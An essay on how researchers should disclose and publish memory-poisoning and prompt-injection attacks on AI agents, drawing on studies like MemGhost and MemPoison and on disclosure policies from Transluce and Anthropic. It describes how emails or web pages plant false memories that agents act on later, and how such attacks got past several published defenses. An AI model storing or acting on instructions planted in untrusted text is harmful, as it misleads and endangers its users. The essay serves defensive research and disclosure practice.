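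Checking each step for a broken permission can also miss the attack as a whole. Palo Alto Networks warns in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* that an attacker can plant fragments that look harmless separately and take effect only when the agent later combines them. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an add-on posing as a finance tool led the agent to tell users to install malware. The attack never reached OpenClaw's checks on commands.

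The developers have the better argument about how a model uses its memories, because nobody can patch a model so that it never believes a false one. But the researchers have the better argument about how memories are written, since software can record that a sentence came from a web page and refuse to load it automatically, as OpenClaw now does. That fix is specific enough for developers to implement and researchers to test. Suwansathit and colleagues want to extend the approach to all text that enters the model's context, so that an agent's permission to use a tool depends on who gave the instruction.

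The boundary test also favors developers who make few security promises. OpenClaw has documented a limit on what untrusted memories can do, so researchers can show when that limit fails. A competitor that saved any claim it read on a web page as a user preference would have no such limit to break, so it would count as having fewer vulnerabilities under a strict boundary test.

Developers could avoid this by all adopting the rule that **text from outsiders must not enter automatically loaded memory as the user's own unless the user approves it.** A researcher could test that with an invented hotel preference in his own account. Rules that require researchers to demonstrate harm encourage him to go further, as Rehberger did when he planted a memory that leaked conversations, and make a safe experiment less likely to get a flaw fixed.

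## What should be disclosed when no outside system was shown to be vulnerable?

A researcher may have a duty to tell a developer about a weakness even if a bounty program refuses the report. If a memory experiment never touches a product that anyone else uses, no company has a vulnerability to confirm, but the same weakness may exist in other people's software. What the researcher should disclose, and to whom, depends on how close the experiment came to a system that others rely on.

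### Four levels of evidence

The weakest evidence comes from a toy agent, a short program the researcher wrote. If the agent stores every claim it reads, the cause may be a careless line in the researcher's own code. Only the researcher can fix that, so he has no duty to notify anyone else. If he publishes the code, he should put a warning at the top, because people copy example code into real products.

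A published framework that he runs on his own computer is different, because other people run the same software. Its maintainers and companies that build on it can change it. He should repeat the test on the current release with its default settings, then notify the maintainers privately before he publishes. This applies even if the project excludes such findings from its definition of a vulnerability, because the maintainers may still want to know about them.

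When a researcher tests a commercial model in their own harness, the result depends on both the model and the harness, which can determine whether the model stores a false memory at all. The researcher should report the finding to the provider, because the provider can adjust the model's training or safeguards, but the test does not show that any product stores the false memory.

An effect in a live product puts users at risk immediately, so the researcher owes the operator full coordinated disclosure and must specify which stage the tests confirmed. The live tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, for example, covered only the writing stage.

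| Evidence | Who can act | Notice owed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The researcher's own toy agent | The researcher | None outside, unless the cause is a component that others use |
| 2. A published framework, run locally | Its maintainers and the companies that build on it | Private notice to the maintainers before publication |
| 3. A commercial model in a test harness | The model provider; builders of similar harnesses | Notice to the provider, usually in advance, with the harness described |
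| 4. A live product | The operator and its suppliers | Coordinated disclosure with a deadline |

Some studies fall between two rows. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested the commercial coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in a sandboxed workspace with synthetic contents. Because the agents were the actual products, the results are stronger evidence about them than results from an imitation harness would be. The companies can also reproduce the results easily, so a researcher in this position has little reason not to tell them in advance.

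### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that evaluates AI systems, has a disclosure policy that separates flaws developers can patch from those they may not be able to. Under Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026), dated August 27, a reproducible weakness is a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
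- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally reports such a vulnerability to the developer before the public. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally discloses the vulnerability publicly within 60 days of notifying the developer. The two can agree on a longer wait if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

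Most other problems with how a model behaves, such as flattery or deception, are behavioral flaws under the policy. Transluce decides case by case whether to disclose these flaws and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a reasonable and specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable period, and whether secrecy during that period would help or harm the public. Disclosure can be safer than secrecy if it helps people choose better products and is of little use to attackers.

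Memory poisoning can involve both a security vulnerability and a behavioral flaw. A programmer can change how a harness saves outside text but cannot patch a model's tendency to treat that text as true. A researcher who finds both problems in one experiment should report the first as a possible security vulnerability and the second as a behavioral flaw. It also matters how much the false memory would help an attacker, which is very little for a hotel preference but a great deal for the bank account used to pay invoices.

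The third condition is a poor measure of danger, since a weakness that nobody can fix may be worse than one that is easy to fix. Transluce itself counts universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects, as security vulnerabilities, although a developer may have no specific fix for them. The condition is more useful for deciding when to disclose, because secrecy helps most when someone can use the time to make repairs.

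Transluce wrote the policy to fit requirement 5.4 of a standard called AEF-1, whose full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce describes as a collaborative network of leading independent evaluation organizations. According to Transluce's summary, requirement 5.4 says evaluators must publish and implement a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find during their independent evaluations. The summary mentions no deadline, so the 60 days may be Transluce's own choice. A university team outside the forum could adopt the same rule before its first experiment, when it has no result yet that it is eager to publish.

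### Anthropic's deadlines for software flaws

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a stricter timetable, but it applies to flaws that the company finds in open-source software, and in closed-source software it is authorized to study. It generally does not cover reports that outsiders send to Anthropic.

For vulnerabilities it reports from January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days if the severity is critical or high and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. Earlier reports have a 90-day deadline. A serious flaw reported on December 31, 2026 could therefore stay private until March 31, but one reported the next day only until January 31.

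Anthropic may grant a 14-day extension if the maintainer asks for one and is making progress. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the target falls to seven days, and Anthropic may extend it by another seven. After a patch, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

The company connects these rules to AI tools that find flaws faster and more cheaply. If such tools are widely available, an attacker may soon discover the same flaw, so keeping it secret for a long time protects users less than it used to. That reasoning also applies to memory research, but the timetable is designed for flaws that will be patched.

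### Why patch deadlines suit a model tendency badly

With ordinary software, a patch removes the faulty code, and anyone can check whether a computer has the new version. Retraining a model may only make a bad response less frequent. Suppose a provider retrains its model and a researcher repeats his attack 20 times without success. If the true success rate is r, the chance of 20 failures in a row is:

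(1 − r)²⁰

If an attack succeeds with probability r on each independent attempt, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − r)^20, which equals 5% when r is 13.9%. After 20 failures, the attack could plausibly still work about one time in seven. Fifty failures in a row would lower that figure only to 5.8%. A new model can also resist the attack in the researcher's harness but not in someone else's, so the provider cannot declare the problem fixed for every product that uses the model.

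The 30-day wait after a patch has no clear equivalent either. A provider that runs the model on its own computers can change it for all its customers at once. But if people have downloaded the weights, old copies can remain in use for years, longer than any reasonable wait.

Secrecy also protects less when the weakness is general. Attackers already know that models can treat false memories as true. They would learn much more from a text optimized to plant such a memory. A researcher can withhold that text and still report the weakness.

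A deadline is still necessary, because without one a provider could postpone publication indefinitely by saying that research continues. For a model tendency, **the deadline should depend on how long the provider needs to respond, rather than how long a patch would take.** Thirty days is a sensible default. In that time a provider can check the researcher's setup, warn the companies that build on the model, and say whether its own products behave differently. If the provider commits to a particular safeguard by a set date, the researcher can wait until then.

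### MemGhost and the order of events

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) shows how the timing of disclosure can go wrong. The researchers built MemGhost, a program that writes emails meant to plant false memories in personal agents. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the memory, gave the user no sign of it, and acted on it in a later session.

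In 56 test cases, the MemGhost attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and Sonnet 4.6. These rates come from background runs, in which the agent checks mail on a schedule while the user is away, according to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026). When a user was present and asked the agent to list what it had checked and done, the rates fell to 1.8% and 23.2%, respectively.

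Zhang and colleagues ran these experiments in isolated containers with a simulated mail server and invented users, so the results are evidence about published frameworks and commercial models, but not about any live service. In their ethics statement, they promise to report their findings "prior to publication" to the developers of the affected frameworks, such as OpenClaw and NanoClaw, and to the model providers.

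The preprint became public on July 6. The Hacker News' *Data Poisoning* index dates the site's article to July 13. Yechao Zhang, the first author, told The Hacker News that the team notified OpenClaw's security team on July 14, eight days after the preprint appeared. If "publication" means a later conference or journal version, the team may still have kept its promise. The distinction hardly matters to OpenClaw's users, because attackers can also read a preprint.

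According to Zhang, OpenClaw had not responded substantively by July 16. Two days is too soon to call a project unresponsive. OpenClaw did raise a useful objection in its reply to The Hacker News. In its security guidance, it tells operators to send untrusted email through a separate reader agent, which has no memory, file or shell tools and passes only a summary to the main agent. The researchers did not test that arrangement, but they could have done so and included the result if they had written to OpenClaw a month earlier.

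OpenClaw also maintained that prompt injection alone is out of scope, and MemGhost needs only the agent's own permission to write memories. But OpenClaw said it was considering source records, audit logs and confirmation prompts for memories that come from outside. A finding can therefore be useful to maintainers even if they don't classify it as a vulnerability.

The ethics statement also leaves out the makers of three published defenses that MemGhost got past in the team's tests, who might have wanted notice. DataSentinel, which screens incoming text, missed about 92% of the hostile emails. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in such text, still stored the false memory 49% of the time. AgentDoG, which reviews an agent's actions, missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% on the other agent. Developers who rely on these tools need to know about these failures, and the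 tools' makers are best placed to tell them.

Zhang told The Hacker News that after the preprint, the team also connected OpenClaw to a real Gmail account and sent it messages from another account that the team controlled. In more than half of the cases, the false entry still ended up in memory and the user got no explicit notice. The July statement that the team had targeted no live production environment does not cover this later test, so the updated paper needs a new statement. However, the agent was still the team's own installation, and the main fix still has to come from agent developers. Zhang and colleagues argue that an email system can check whether a sender may use an address, but that this check cannot determine whether an agent should store the message in memory.

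### Who told whom

Disclosure records for memory attacks are uneven. The table adds Rehberger's ChatGPT finding and EchoLeak, an attack in which, according to The Hacker News, a single email made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal internal company data. EchoLeak did not depend on lasting memory, but it shows how disclosure can work when the product is live and the company can fix the flaw.

| Researchers | Evidence | Who received notice | Date | Reply |
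|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, MemGhost | Local frameworks and commercial models | OpenClaw; the preprint also promises notice to other developers | July 14, 2026, after the preprint | Nothing substantive by July 16 |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Commercial models in test harnesses; writing on live products | Unclear; the team checked support channels at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Unclear | Unclear |
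| Rehberger, ChatGPT memory | Live product | OpenAI | May 2024 | Closed as a safety issue; a fix for the later data leak in September 2024 |
| Aim Security, EchoLeak | Live product | Microsoft | Public disclosure in June 2025 | Rated critical and patched |

The MemGhost preprint gives no dates or replies because the team had not yet sent the notices its ethics statement describes. The statement by Pulipaka and colleagues does not make clear whether anyone at the three companies received a report. Readers cannot tell from such statements whether a developer ignored a warning or never got one. A disclosure statement should therefore name each recipient and give the date of the notice, the version tested and the reply. If a researcher decided no notice was necessary, one sentence explaining why is enough.

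### Does a purely local result create a duty?

There is a good case that researchers who found no vulnerability in an outside system have nothing to disclose. Coordinated disclosure exists to protect people who use a faulty product, and a toy agent has no users. A warning about a product the researcher never tested may be false, and reading it would still take someone's time. Sending a letter about every prompt injection experiment would also add to the backlog that small projects already face.

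Calls for broader reporting only partly answer this argument. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that providers create dedicated flaw-reporting programs, publish disclosure policies and promise not to take legal action. HackerOne supports these recommendations and argues for a "default to disclosure" when independent evaluators find flaws in AI systems. These proposals would make it easier to report a flaw in a provider's system, but they do not establish that a weakness in a student's toy agent is such a flaw.

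A weakness found in a local test system can transfer to other systems. Zhang and colleagues developed their attack against a shadow agent, a local imitation of a personal assistant, and then used it on software that other people run. Across different attacks, the score for getting a memory stored in the shadow agent had a correlation of 0.87 with effectiveness on the real frameworks, where 1 would be a perfect match. When a change to an attack raised its score in the shadow agent, it also raised the success rate elsewhere more than 90% of the time, on average. An attacker could use a local agent in the same way, so the fact that an attack has only been shown to work in a laboratory is weak evidence that other systems are safe.

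These figures do not apply to every toy agent. The team designed its shadow agent to resemble real ones and ran the comparison with GPT-5.4, which was also one of the target models. Results from a fifty-line program with no safeguards would predict much less about real agents. Pulipaka and colleagues got widely differing results from one model in three harnesses, which is a reason not to assume that an attack will transfer.

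Whether a researcher should disclose a weakness depends on its cause, which he can check by replacing his own code with a published component. If the weakness remains, it affects software that others use, and he should notify the maintainers even though he attacked no outside system. If it disappears, the mistake was in his own code. This check usually takes an afternoon, far less time than the original study.

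When the cause remains uncertain, the researcher can send a short notice that does not claim a vulnerability. He should name the component, say that he tested it only locally, and offer details on request. Developers can read that in a minute and are less likely to dismiss it than an exaggerated report. Similarly, Transluce may inform other affected developers, and the platforms that host their systems, of security vulnerabilities that it reasonably believes may transfer, but it does not promise to do so.

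### When a developer does not answer

Researchers should not have to wait indefinitely for a reply. If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an external coordinator, an organization that helps researchers and developers reach each other, and to publish when the normal period ends. The security company HiddenLayer also sets a 15-day limit in its *Responsible disclosure policy*. If a vendor misses it, HiddenLayer publishes the vulnerability details after 45 days.

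The rules differ when a developer is hostile rather than silent. Transluce may withhold advance notice from developers that have no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This protects the researcher and gives developers a reason to treat researchers better, but it can also leave users exposed to a flaw that the developer learns about from the news. An external coordinator is often the better choice, since it can warn the developer without putting the researcher in direct contact with a company that might sue.

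Some developers have no channel for receiving reports. This should become less common in Europe, where a new AI security standard, ETSI EN 304 223, requires organizations that develop or operate AI systems to publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* notes that the standard is not mandatory but is likely to influence regulators and buyers. When a developer has no reporting channel, a researcher should try the project's security contact, then a named maintainer, and keep a record of both attempts.

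### Flaws with many owners

Memory weaknesses often affect several companies. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists four agent attacks from July 2026, including memory poisoning. They came from four research teams in ten days, and Constantin attributes all four to the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues also consider the weakness systemic, because their emails worked on several models, frameworks and memory systems without being adjusted for each one.

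Many disclosure policies are easier to apply when one organization is responsible. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, for example, directs notice to the organization "best positioned to address" the vulnerability. For a memory flaw, that is usually whoever maintains the code that controls what is saved, since one change there can protect every product built on it. If the same flaw arose independently in several frameworks, no single maintainer can fix it in all of them.

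When a pattern affects many projects, Anthropic aims to inform the affected parties and give every maintainer the help they need before the finding becomes public. This is fair to small projects, which might otherwise learn of the flaw after their larger competitors have fixed it. However, each additional recipient makes an early leak more likely. If ten recipients each had an independent 2% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The researcher should therefore notify everyone on the same day, set one publication date, and describe the weakness and its remedy without attaching a working attack, which recipients can request if they need it to test a repair.

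### One report for many recipients

A researcher who writes to ten developers also has to fill in ten different forms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The longest form has 53 fields and the shortest has seven. Some systems accept only vulnerabilities, while others are for incidents that have already caused harm. Three allow anonymous reports: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, the AI Incident Database, and CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University. Eight systems coordinate with other organizations, but recipients do not share reports by default, so the researcher has to notify everyone.

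FLARE-AI, the team's proposed remedy, is an open-source form that produces a standardized report and can send it to several developers, coordinators and incident registries. The form has six required fields and 17 to 30 in total, depending on the answers. Researchers can also download the report and send it themselves. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and has put an early demonstration online.

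The form suits memory research because it accepts every kind of flaw. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Under that definition, a researcher can report a weakness before it has harmed anyone or been used to get past a login. Developers told the team that they need to know the model's version and how the researcher reached it, such as through a website or another company's product. Many forms have no separate fields for these details. A report on agent memory should also list the harness, the memory program and the stages that the researcher measured.

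FLARE-AI is most useful for sending the same facts to every party at once, which would have helped a study like MemGhost. But a common form cannot make recipients agree on what counts as a vulnerability. OpenClaw could still close a perfect report as prompt injection.

For a flaw in a particular version of a framework, researchers may also want a CVE number, a public identifier that lets users check whether their software has the flaw. The CVE Program has rules for AI researchers who can assign these numbers themselves, and expects them to notify the supplier before disclosing the flaw publicly. A CVE number is much less suitable for a model tendency, because the tendency can appear with one harness and not with another.

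### A decision procedure, applied to one case

Suppose a researcher builds an agent from his own harness, an open-source memory program and a commercial model. The agent reads a test web page that contains a false claim about the user's favorite hotel chain. In 14 of 20 attempts, it saves the claim as the user's preference. The researcher hasn't tested any live product, and he wants to publish.

1. **Find the component responsible.** He replaces his harness with the memory program's own published example, and the claim still enters memory in 12 of 20 attempts. With another company's model the count is 13. When he removes the memory program and lets the model write its own memories, it is 1. The memory program is the likely cause.
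2. **Check whether other people use it.** The weakness appears in the current release with default settings, so he has evidence about a published framework. He has none about the commercial products built on it.
3. **Ask who could fix it, and how.** The maintainers could make the program record that a sentence came from a web page and keep it out of the user's preferences. A hotel preference does little damage, but the same route might admit a false bank account. He mentions that possibility and does not test it. Because a specific fix exists and the possible harm is concrete, he treats the finding as a security vulnerability.
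4. **Notify them and set a date.** He writes to the maintainers privately on November 2, 2026, with his test records and a 60-day limit that ends on January 1. Changing the model made little difference, so he has no particular finding to report to either model provider.
5. **Follow up on silence.** By November 17 nobody has answered, and he asks CERT/CC for help. On December 1 a maintainer replies that the project treats prompt injection as out of scope and plans no change.
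6. **Decide whether more waiting would protect anyone.** The maintainers will not use the remaining month, but two companies that build assistants on the program could add their own check before saving a memory. He tells both of them that day and keeps the January date. When he publishes, he describes a weakness in one release of the memory program, says that he tested no commercial assistant, and includes the dates of his notices and the maintainer's reply.

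## What should be published, and in what form?

The researcher in the last example can publish on January 1, but he still has to choose what to publish. A memory study can produce a finding, aggregate success rates, harmless test cases, working payloads and code that generates payloads. A payload is the exact text that makes an agent store a false memory.

| Release | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
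|---|---|---|
| The finding | A reason to check their own memory code, and the stage to check | Confirmation that an approach works |
| Aggregate success rates | A way to compare models and memory systems | A list of the weakest targets |
| Harmless test cases | A check they can repeat after every update | Almost nothing |
| Working payloads | A test of their defense against the real attack | Text to copy, for as long as it works |
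| Code that generates payloads | New attacks to try against each new defense | The same new attacks, on demand |

Publishing only the finding seldom gives attackers much they could not already read elsewhere. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), which studies instructions that an agent stores in one session and carries out in a later one, cites three other papers on the same kind of attack. Some people already plant recommendations in AI memory for profit, according to a February 2026 Microsoft report cited by Pulipaka and colleagues.

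Success rates are more useful to both sides. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried an attack on the Hermes agent with seven models. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with Qwen3-max, 71% with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers should publish such figures because a company can use them to choose a model, while an attacker usually doesn't know which model a stranger's agent runs.

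### Canary Commons

HOL's *Canary Commons* is a public collection of 100 harmless test cases for agents that read untrusted text. Ten cases concern memory and the agent's workspace. In the others, the text appears in documentation (25), code contributions and issue reports (20), MCP tools (20), agent skills (15) and software packages (10). Some of these also test memory. Of the first 60 cases, which cover only documentation, code contributions and MCP tools, ten include a request for the agent to store something for later sessions.

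These ten cases tell the agent to store a synthetic marker, a numbered label with no other meaning. The agent passes if it doesn't save the marker without an explicit request from its user. Cases that tell the agent to send data use an address ending in ".invalid", which can't receive anything. HOL includes no real credentials, malware or destructive commands.

Developers can easily run these cases after each update, but a pass is weak evidence that an agent would resist a skilled attacker. The ten storage requests are undisguised commands, while a planted memory can read like an ordinary fact. The requests also test only whether the agent writes the entry, not what it would do with one already in its memory.

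HOL divides the collection into training cases and held-out cases, and contributors cannot choose which group their cases join. However, it publishes both groups on the same page, so a developer could easily train a model on the held-out cases, even by accident, and get a misleadingly good score.

### Transluce's grounds for withholding

Transluce tries to give developers specific, reproducible examples, but it may withhold some attack strings so that it can check whether a fix works in general. In its disclosure policy, Transluce calls this reason for withholding "evaluation integrity."

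Suppose a researcher has 100 working payloads, sends the developer 70 and keeps 30 to test the repair. If the developer blocks only the 70 texts it has seen, the other 30 will still work. If none of the 30 works after the repair, the result is fairly reassuring. Assuming independent attempts, an attack that still succeeded 10% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of failing 30 times in a row (0.9³⁰).

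The 30 payloads must differ from the others in more than the false memory they carry. Pulipaka and colleagues, for example, put many different false memories into one reusable template. A filter that recognized that template would stop all of them but might not stop an attacker who used another. The researcher should therefore withhold at least one template entirely.

The other ground is information hazard. Transluce may withhold details that would foreseeably cause more harm than benefit, especially if they would mainly help malicious actors and nobody could feasibly patch the flaw, as when people have already downloaded the model's weights. An optimized payload that works on a downloadable model could qualify, but a web page with a false claim about someone's favorite hotel chain would not, since anyone could write one. Transluce may also give the developer more detail than it gives the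 public.

### What the memory studies released

Wang and colleagues have put their attack code on GitHub. They write in their ethics statement that they avoid releasing system-specific vulnerabilities or sensitive configurations that could make direct exploitation easier. They also promise to release the code in a "research-oriented form," but that phrase does not limit what anyone can do with the code. Dash and colleagues include an appendix with example attack texts for six classes of memory poisoning.

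Yang and colleagues promise to release their benchmark data, the code that builds their task sequences, the connections to each memory system and their evaluation scripts. They do not list the program that optimizes payloads, which raised attack success by about 2% to 31%. Leaving it out is sensible, whether or not the team intended it, but the paper describes the optimizer in some detail, so a capable team could rebuild it.

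Zhang and colleagues promised to share their attack patterns and test cases with the affected developers, and they mention no public release. They have more reason for restraint than most, because MemGhost is a trained model that writes a new attack email in one pass without access to the victim's agent. Someone with a copy could use it without understanding how the attack works.

Pulipaka and colleagues publish aggregate rates and describe how they searched for their attack text. In their ethics appendix, they acknowledge that the work has "clear dual-use implications," meaning it could help attackers as well as defenders.

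### What security conferences require

Conferences generally push researchers to release artifacts such as code and data. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) requires every submission to USENIX Security '27, one of the main academic security conferences, to include an Open Science appendix. The appendix must describe the paper's artifacts or explain why the authors cannot provide them. If the authors can make an artifact public, USENIX accepts the paper only on condition that they do.

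USENIX recognizes "adversarial risk" as a reason to keep an artifact private. It still wants reviewers to see the artifact in confidence if at all possible, and it tells authors to note in the appendix what they will not publish. This policy suits memory research well because reviewers can check a payload without the public getting a copy. It also means a team has to decide what to withhold before submitting the paper.

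For its 2026 conference, USENIX required final papers to include an ethics appendix analyzing how the work affects each group of stakeholders or justifying another approach. The appendix is no longer mandatory, but USENIX strongly encourages one and may still reject a paper on ethical grounds. CCS, the conference where *MemPoison* will appear in November, referred its 2026 authors to the USENIX ethics guidelines and warned them that ethics board approval is not always enough to show that research was ethical.

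Memory researchers should write the appendix anyway, with details readers can check. An earlier version of *Injection-Execution Dissociation* stated that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had received the findings before release. The current version withdraws that statement as incorrect. Listing the date and recipient of each notice would probably have exposed the error sooner.

Peer review does not justify delaying a warning about a vulnerability. USENIX lets authors disclose vulnerabilities to vendors or the public while their paper is under review. Authors who need more time before publication can ask for an embargo. For a paper accepted in the first of the two review cycles, an embargo can delay publication until August 11, 2027, nearly seven months after the deadline for final versions.

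### Where the code is hosted

GitHub generally allows exploit code published for research. It clarified its rules in June 2021, a few months after removing a researcher's exploit for Microsoft's Exchange email server. The rules forbid using GitHub in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example to deliver malware to victims. If attackers widely abuse a piece of research code through the site, GitHub may put it behind a login or, as a last resort, remove it. These rules would normally allow a memory attack published for study.

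Deleting code from GitHub does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. Researchers may also have to archive the code permanently. The *Submission instructions* from secartifacts, which explain how security conferences check artifacts, require a permanent link on an archive such as Zenodo and do not accept GitHub. A team that follows them will mostly be unable to withdraw its code later, so it should leave out anything it might regret publishing.

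### Full release or staged release?

Supporters of full release argue that other researchers cannot replicate a result or test a defense without the attack itself. The memory studies offer good evidence for the second point. Wang and colleagues tested a defense that rewrites text before the agent stores it or searches its memory. AgentPoison, the 2024 attack, never succeeded against this defense. MINJA succeeded in 27% to 30% of attempts, and the new attack in 77% to 89%. A developer who had only the AgentPoison payloads would have thought the defense was perfect.

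A fixed set of payloads, even a large one, can make a defense look stronger than it is. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a system prompt that a program had refined to resist memory poisoning. With this defense, the original attack planted behavior memories in Kimi K2.6 in 6.2% of attempts. When the researchers let the attack adapt to the defended prompt, the rate rose to 64.6%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, it stayed at zero. Defenders need the code that generates the payloads to find such differences, but that code would also help an attacker most.

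The argument from replication is weaker for hosted models. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* warns that its results on these models may not reproduce if the providers update them, even for someone who has all the materials. Replication works best with downloadable models because everyone can run the same version, but those models are also the hardest to patch.

Staged release means publishing the less dangerous material first and the rest later, or only to some people. The case for it depends on how much attackers gain from optimized text. Pulipaka and colleagues found that their optimized attack almost always planted its memory in GPT-5.5, while an older attack rarely did. Withholding the optimized text therefore leaves most attackers with a much weaker method. But a determined attacker can follow the published description and repeat the search, so withholding the text delays that attacker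 without stopping them.

These experiments measure only what an attack can do. Nobody appears to have measured whether releasing a memory attack leads to more real attacks, or whether withholding one prevents any, so both sides are guessing about the effect that matters most.

Under that uncertainty, staged release is the better default, because a researcher cannot take back what is already public. It should apply only to payloads and the code that generates them. The finding, success rates, harness and harmless test cases should come out with the paper. Working payloads can follow once developers have had their notice period and users have had time to install any fix. The researcher should announce a date for reconsidering anything still withheld, because the delay could otherwise become permanent.

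As a compromise, researchers can keep code that generates payloads private, but run the adaptive attack against defenses that other teams send them and publish the success rate for each. Outsiders then depend on the original team, which may not want its attack to fail. At least one independent group should therefore have a copy of the code, under access controls that software can help enforce.

Some attacks involve nothing worth withholding. If a plain false sentence on a web page enters an agent's memory, describing the finding already reveals the payload, so the researcher with the hotel page can publish everything he made.

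Researchers who include a payload in a paper should replace the false memory it plants with a harmless marker. Many people now ask agents to summarize papers, and an agent that reads the paper also reads the payload. If the payload works as well as reported, it could plant a memory in the reader's own assistant.

### Licenses and notices

A research-only license gives the copyright owner a claim against people who can be found and who care about being sued. For example, the owner can demand that a company stop using the code in a commercial product, or ask a hosting site to remove a copy that breaches the license. Neither step has much effect on an anonymous criminal, who is already breaking more serious laws.

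Copyright protects the code but not the method, so someone who reads the paper can write a new program that does the same thing, and the original's license will not apply to it. The paper may also have a different license from the code. *MemPoison*, for instance, is available under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone reuse the text for any purpose if they give credit. A restriction on the code would not cover attack text printed in such a paper.

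A license that allows only noncommercial research may prevent a company's security team from using the code to test the company's own product. A researcher who wants to restrict use of the code should expressly permit anyone to use it on systems they own or have permission to test.

An "authorized use only" notice is weaker still, because it cannot grant authorization or check whether a user has it. Honest users can learn from it that they need permission, and someone who ignored it would have trouble claiming he didn't know. It may also help show that the researcher published in good faith, although what he chose to release is much better evidence. The notice is most useful next to the command that starts the program, where it can list the permissions a tester needs for the model, the harness, the memory store and any connected accounts.

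## How can software enforce the policy?

Software can do more than display an "authorized use only" notice. For example, it can block connections to any system the permission does not list. The check's effectiveness depends on where it runs and who can turn it off.

### What each mechanism can stop

Notices, checklists and confirmation prompts only record what a user says he intends. A prompt asking whether he has permission may help an honest researcher notice that he has the operator's consent but not the model provider's. It does not stop a dishonest researcher from answering "yes" and running the test, though his answer may count against him later.

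Other checks stop mistakes. A list of permitted targets blocks a test if the researcher mistypes an address or leaves last month's target in a settings file. A tool can require proof of ownership by issuing a random code and starting only after the code appears on the target's website, where only someone who controls the site could put it. An expiry date stops a scheduled job that nobody remembered to cancel. If the default payload plants only a harmless marker, a test that reaches the wrong agent does little damage.

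These checks usually run inside the testing tool, so anyone who can edit the tool can remove them. They also tend to cover only the tester's messages to the agent. If the agent acts on a false memory a week later, that action may never pass through the testing tool.

Controls outside the tool still work when the tool has a bug or the agent misbehaves. They include network rules on the machine that runs the agent, credentials that give access only to test accounts, and memory stores that the researcher can destroy.

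Red Hat (2026) built such controls around OpenClaw. Without them, the agent's tools ran in the same pod (a group of containers) as 22 sensitive environment variables, including API keys and an authentication token. The controls put the tools in a separate pod that could contact only the cluster's name service, which translates names into network addresses. That route still needs monitoring, because an agent can leak data by hiding it in the names it looks up if the service forwards them to the internet.

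Red Hat's strictest setup also screened incoming text for prompt injection. *When Agents Remember Too Much* proposes a similar defense for memory, called AM-Sentry, which applies a policy when an agent saves a memory and screens memories at retrieval. Such filters are useful in a product, but in an experiment they may block the text the researcher wants to study. The experiment's limits should therefore depend on where an entry goes and what the agent does next, rather than on the entry's content.

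### What four testing tools enforce

HackAgent tells users to make sure they can answer yes to all six questions on its permission checklist, including whether they have a security contact and a plan to minimize harm, but its guidelines don't describe any software that checks the answers. The guidelines also include an instruction not to "delete or modify data." Taken literally, this would forbid both planting a memory and removing it afterward, so the written scope has to state an exception.

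HackAgent's *Ethical Guidelines & Security Best Practices* includes sample code for a stricter approach. One sample defines a scope with lists of authorized and forbidden addresses, a one-hour time limit and a maximum of 100 requests per hour. Another sends attacks at a limited rate but never calls the scope check, so a user who copies both must connect them before the address lists take effect. The scope also cannot distinguish between two memory stores behind the same address, and one hour is too short for a test whose effects may appear weeks later.

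SuperClaw, an open-source tool for testing agents such as OpenClaw, has stronger defaults. According to its *Safety & Guardrails*, it blocks targets outside the user's own machine unless the user explicitly allows them, and it requires an authorization token for any remote target. SuperClaw passes this token on without validating it, so the token keeps out unauthorized testers only if the target checks it. Users can change both limits in a settings file. The local-only default also does not restrict what a local agent can reach, which may include the researcher's real email.

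PyRIT is Microsoft's open-source tool for automated attacks on AI systems. Microsoft says its targets can include commercial models, web applications and custom addresses. The capabilities reviewed in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) do not include a check that the tester has permission.

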